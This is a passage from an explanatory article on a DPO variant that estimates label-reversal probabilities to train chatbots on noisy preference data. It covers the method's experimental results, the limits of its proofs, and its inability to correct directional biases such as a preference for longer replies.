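The estimate of ε determines how much each label affects training. Suppose the chatbot gives a label only a 10% chance of being right. Ordinary DPO treats this as a large error and gives the label a weight of 0.90. With an ε of 0.3, the new method reduces the weight to 0.11. At 0.5 it ignores the label, and above 0.5 it trains the chatbot towards the opposite answer. Reducing or reversing a label's effect helps if the label is wrong, but it can also prevent the chatbot from learning from a correct label that it rates as unlikely.

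Xu, Ye and colleagues tested the method by reversing labels in two public datasets. With 40% of labels reversed in the UltraFeedback dataset, a small language model trained by ordinary DPO identified the better reply in 51.9% of clean test pairs, hardly more than chance. The new method reached 70.8%, and the best alternative reached 54.1%. The replies improved less. A language-model judge preferred the new method's replies to those of the original model 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. With no labels reversed, the new method ranked pairs more accurately than ordinary DPO, but its replies were no better.

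The simulated errors suited the method. A formula based on features of the replies determined which labels to reverse. The researchers limited the method to length features in these tests so that it wouldn't match the formula exactly, but length still predicted most of the reversals. Human errors may depend on things that the method doesn't measure, such as whether the rater knows the subject.

Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that the method recovers the same preferences as clean data would if it has the correct reversal probabilities. They also prove that it finds those probabilities quickly if it already predicts people's preferences accurately. Neither result shows that a system can learn preferences and reversal probabilities together from scratch. If raters choose A over B 68% of the time, the share who actually prefer A could be 68% with no reversals, 95% with 30% reversals, or 5% with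 70% reversals. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and the method avoids it only by assuming that reversals follow a particular pattern.

The assumed pattern also excludes many biases. The method uses the average length of the two replies and the size of the difference, but not which reply is longer, so it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 68% of raters prefer A, the shorter reply, but 40% of those raters pick B because it is longer. A then receives 41% of the votes and loses. If 40% of all labels were instead reversed at random, A would receive 54% and win. To correct a bias toward long replies, a developer would have to model its direction, and would need evidence from outside the comparisons that raters who choose long replies don't simply like them better.
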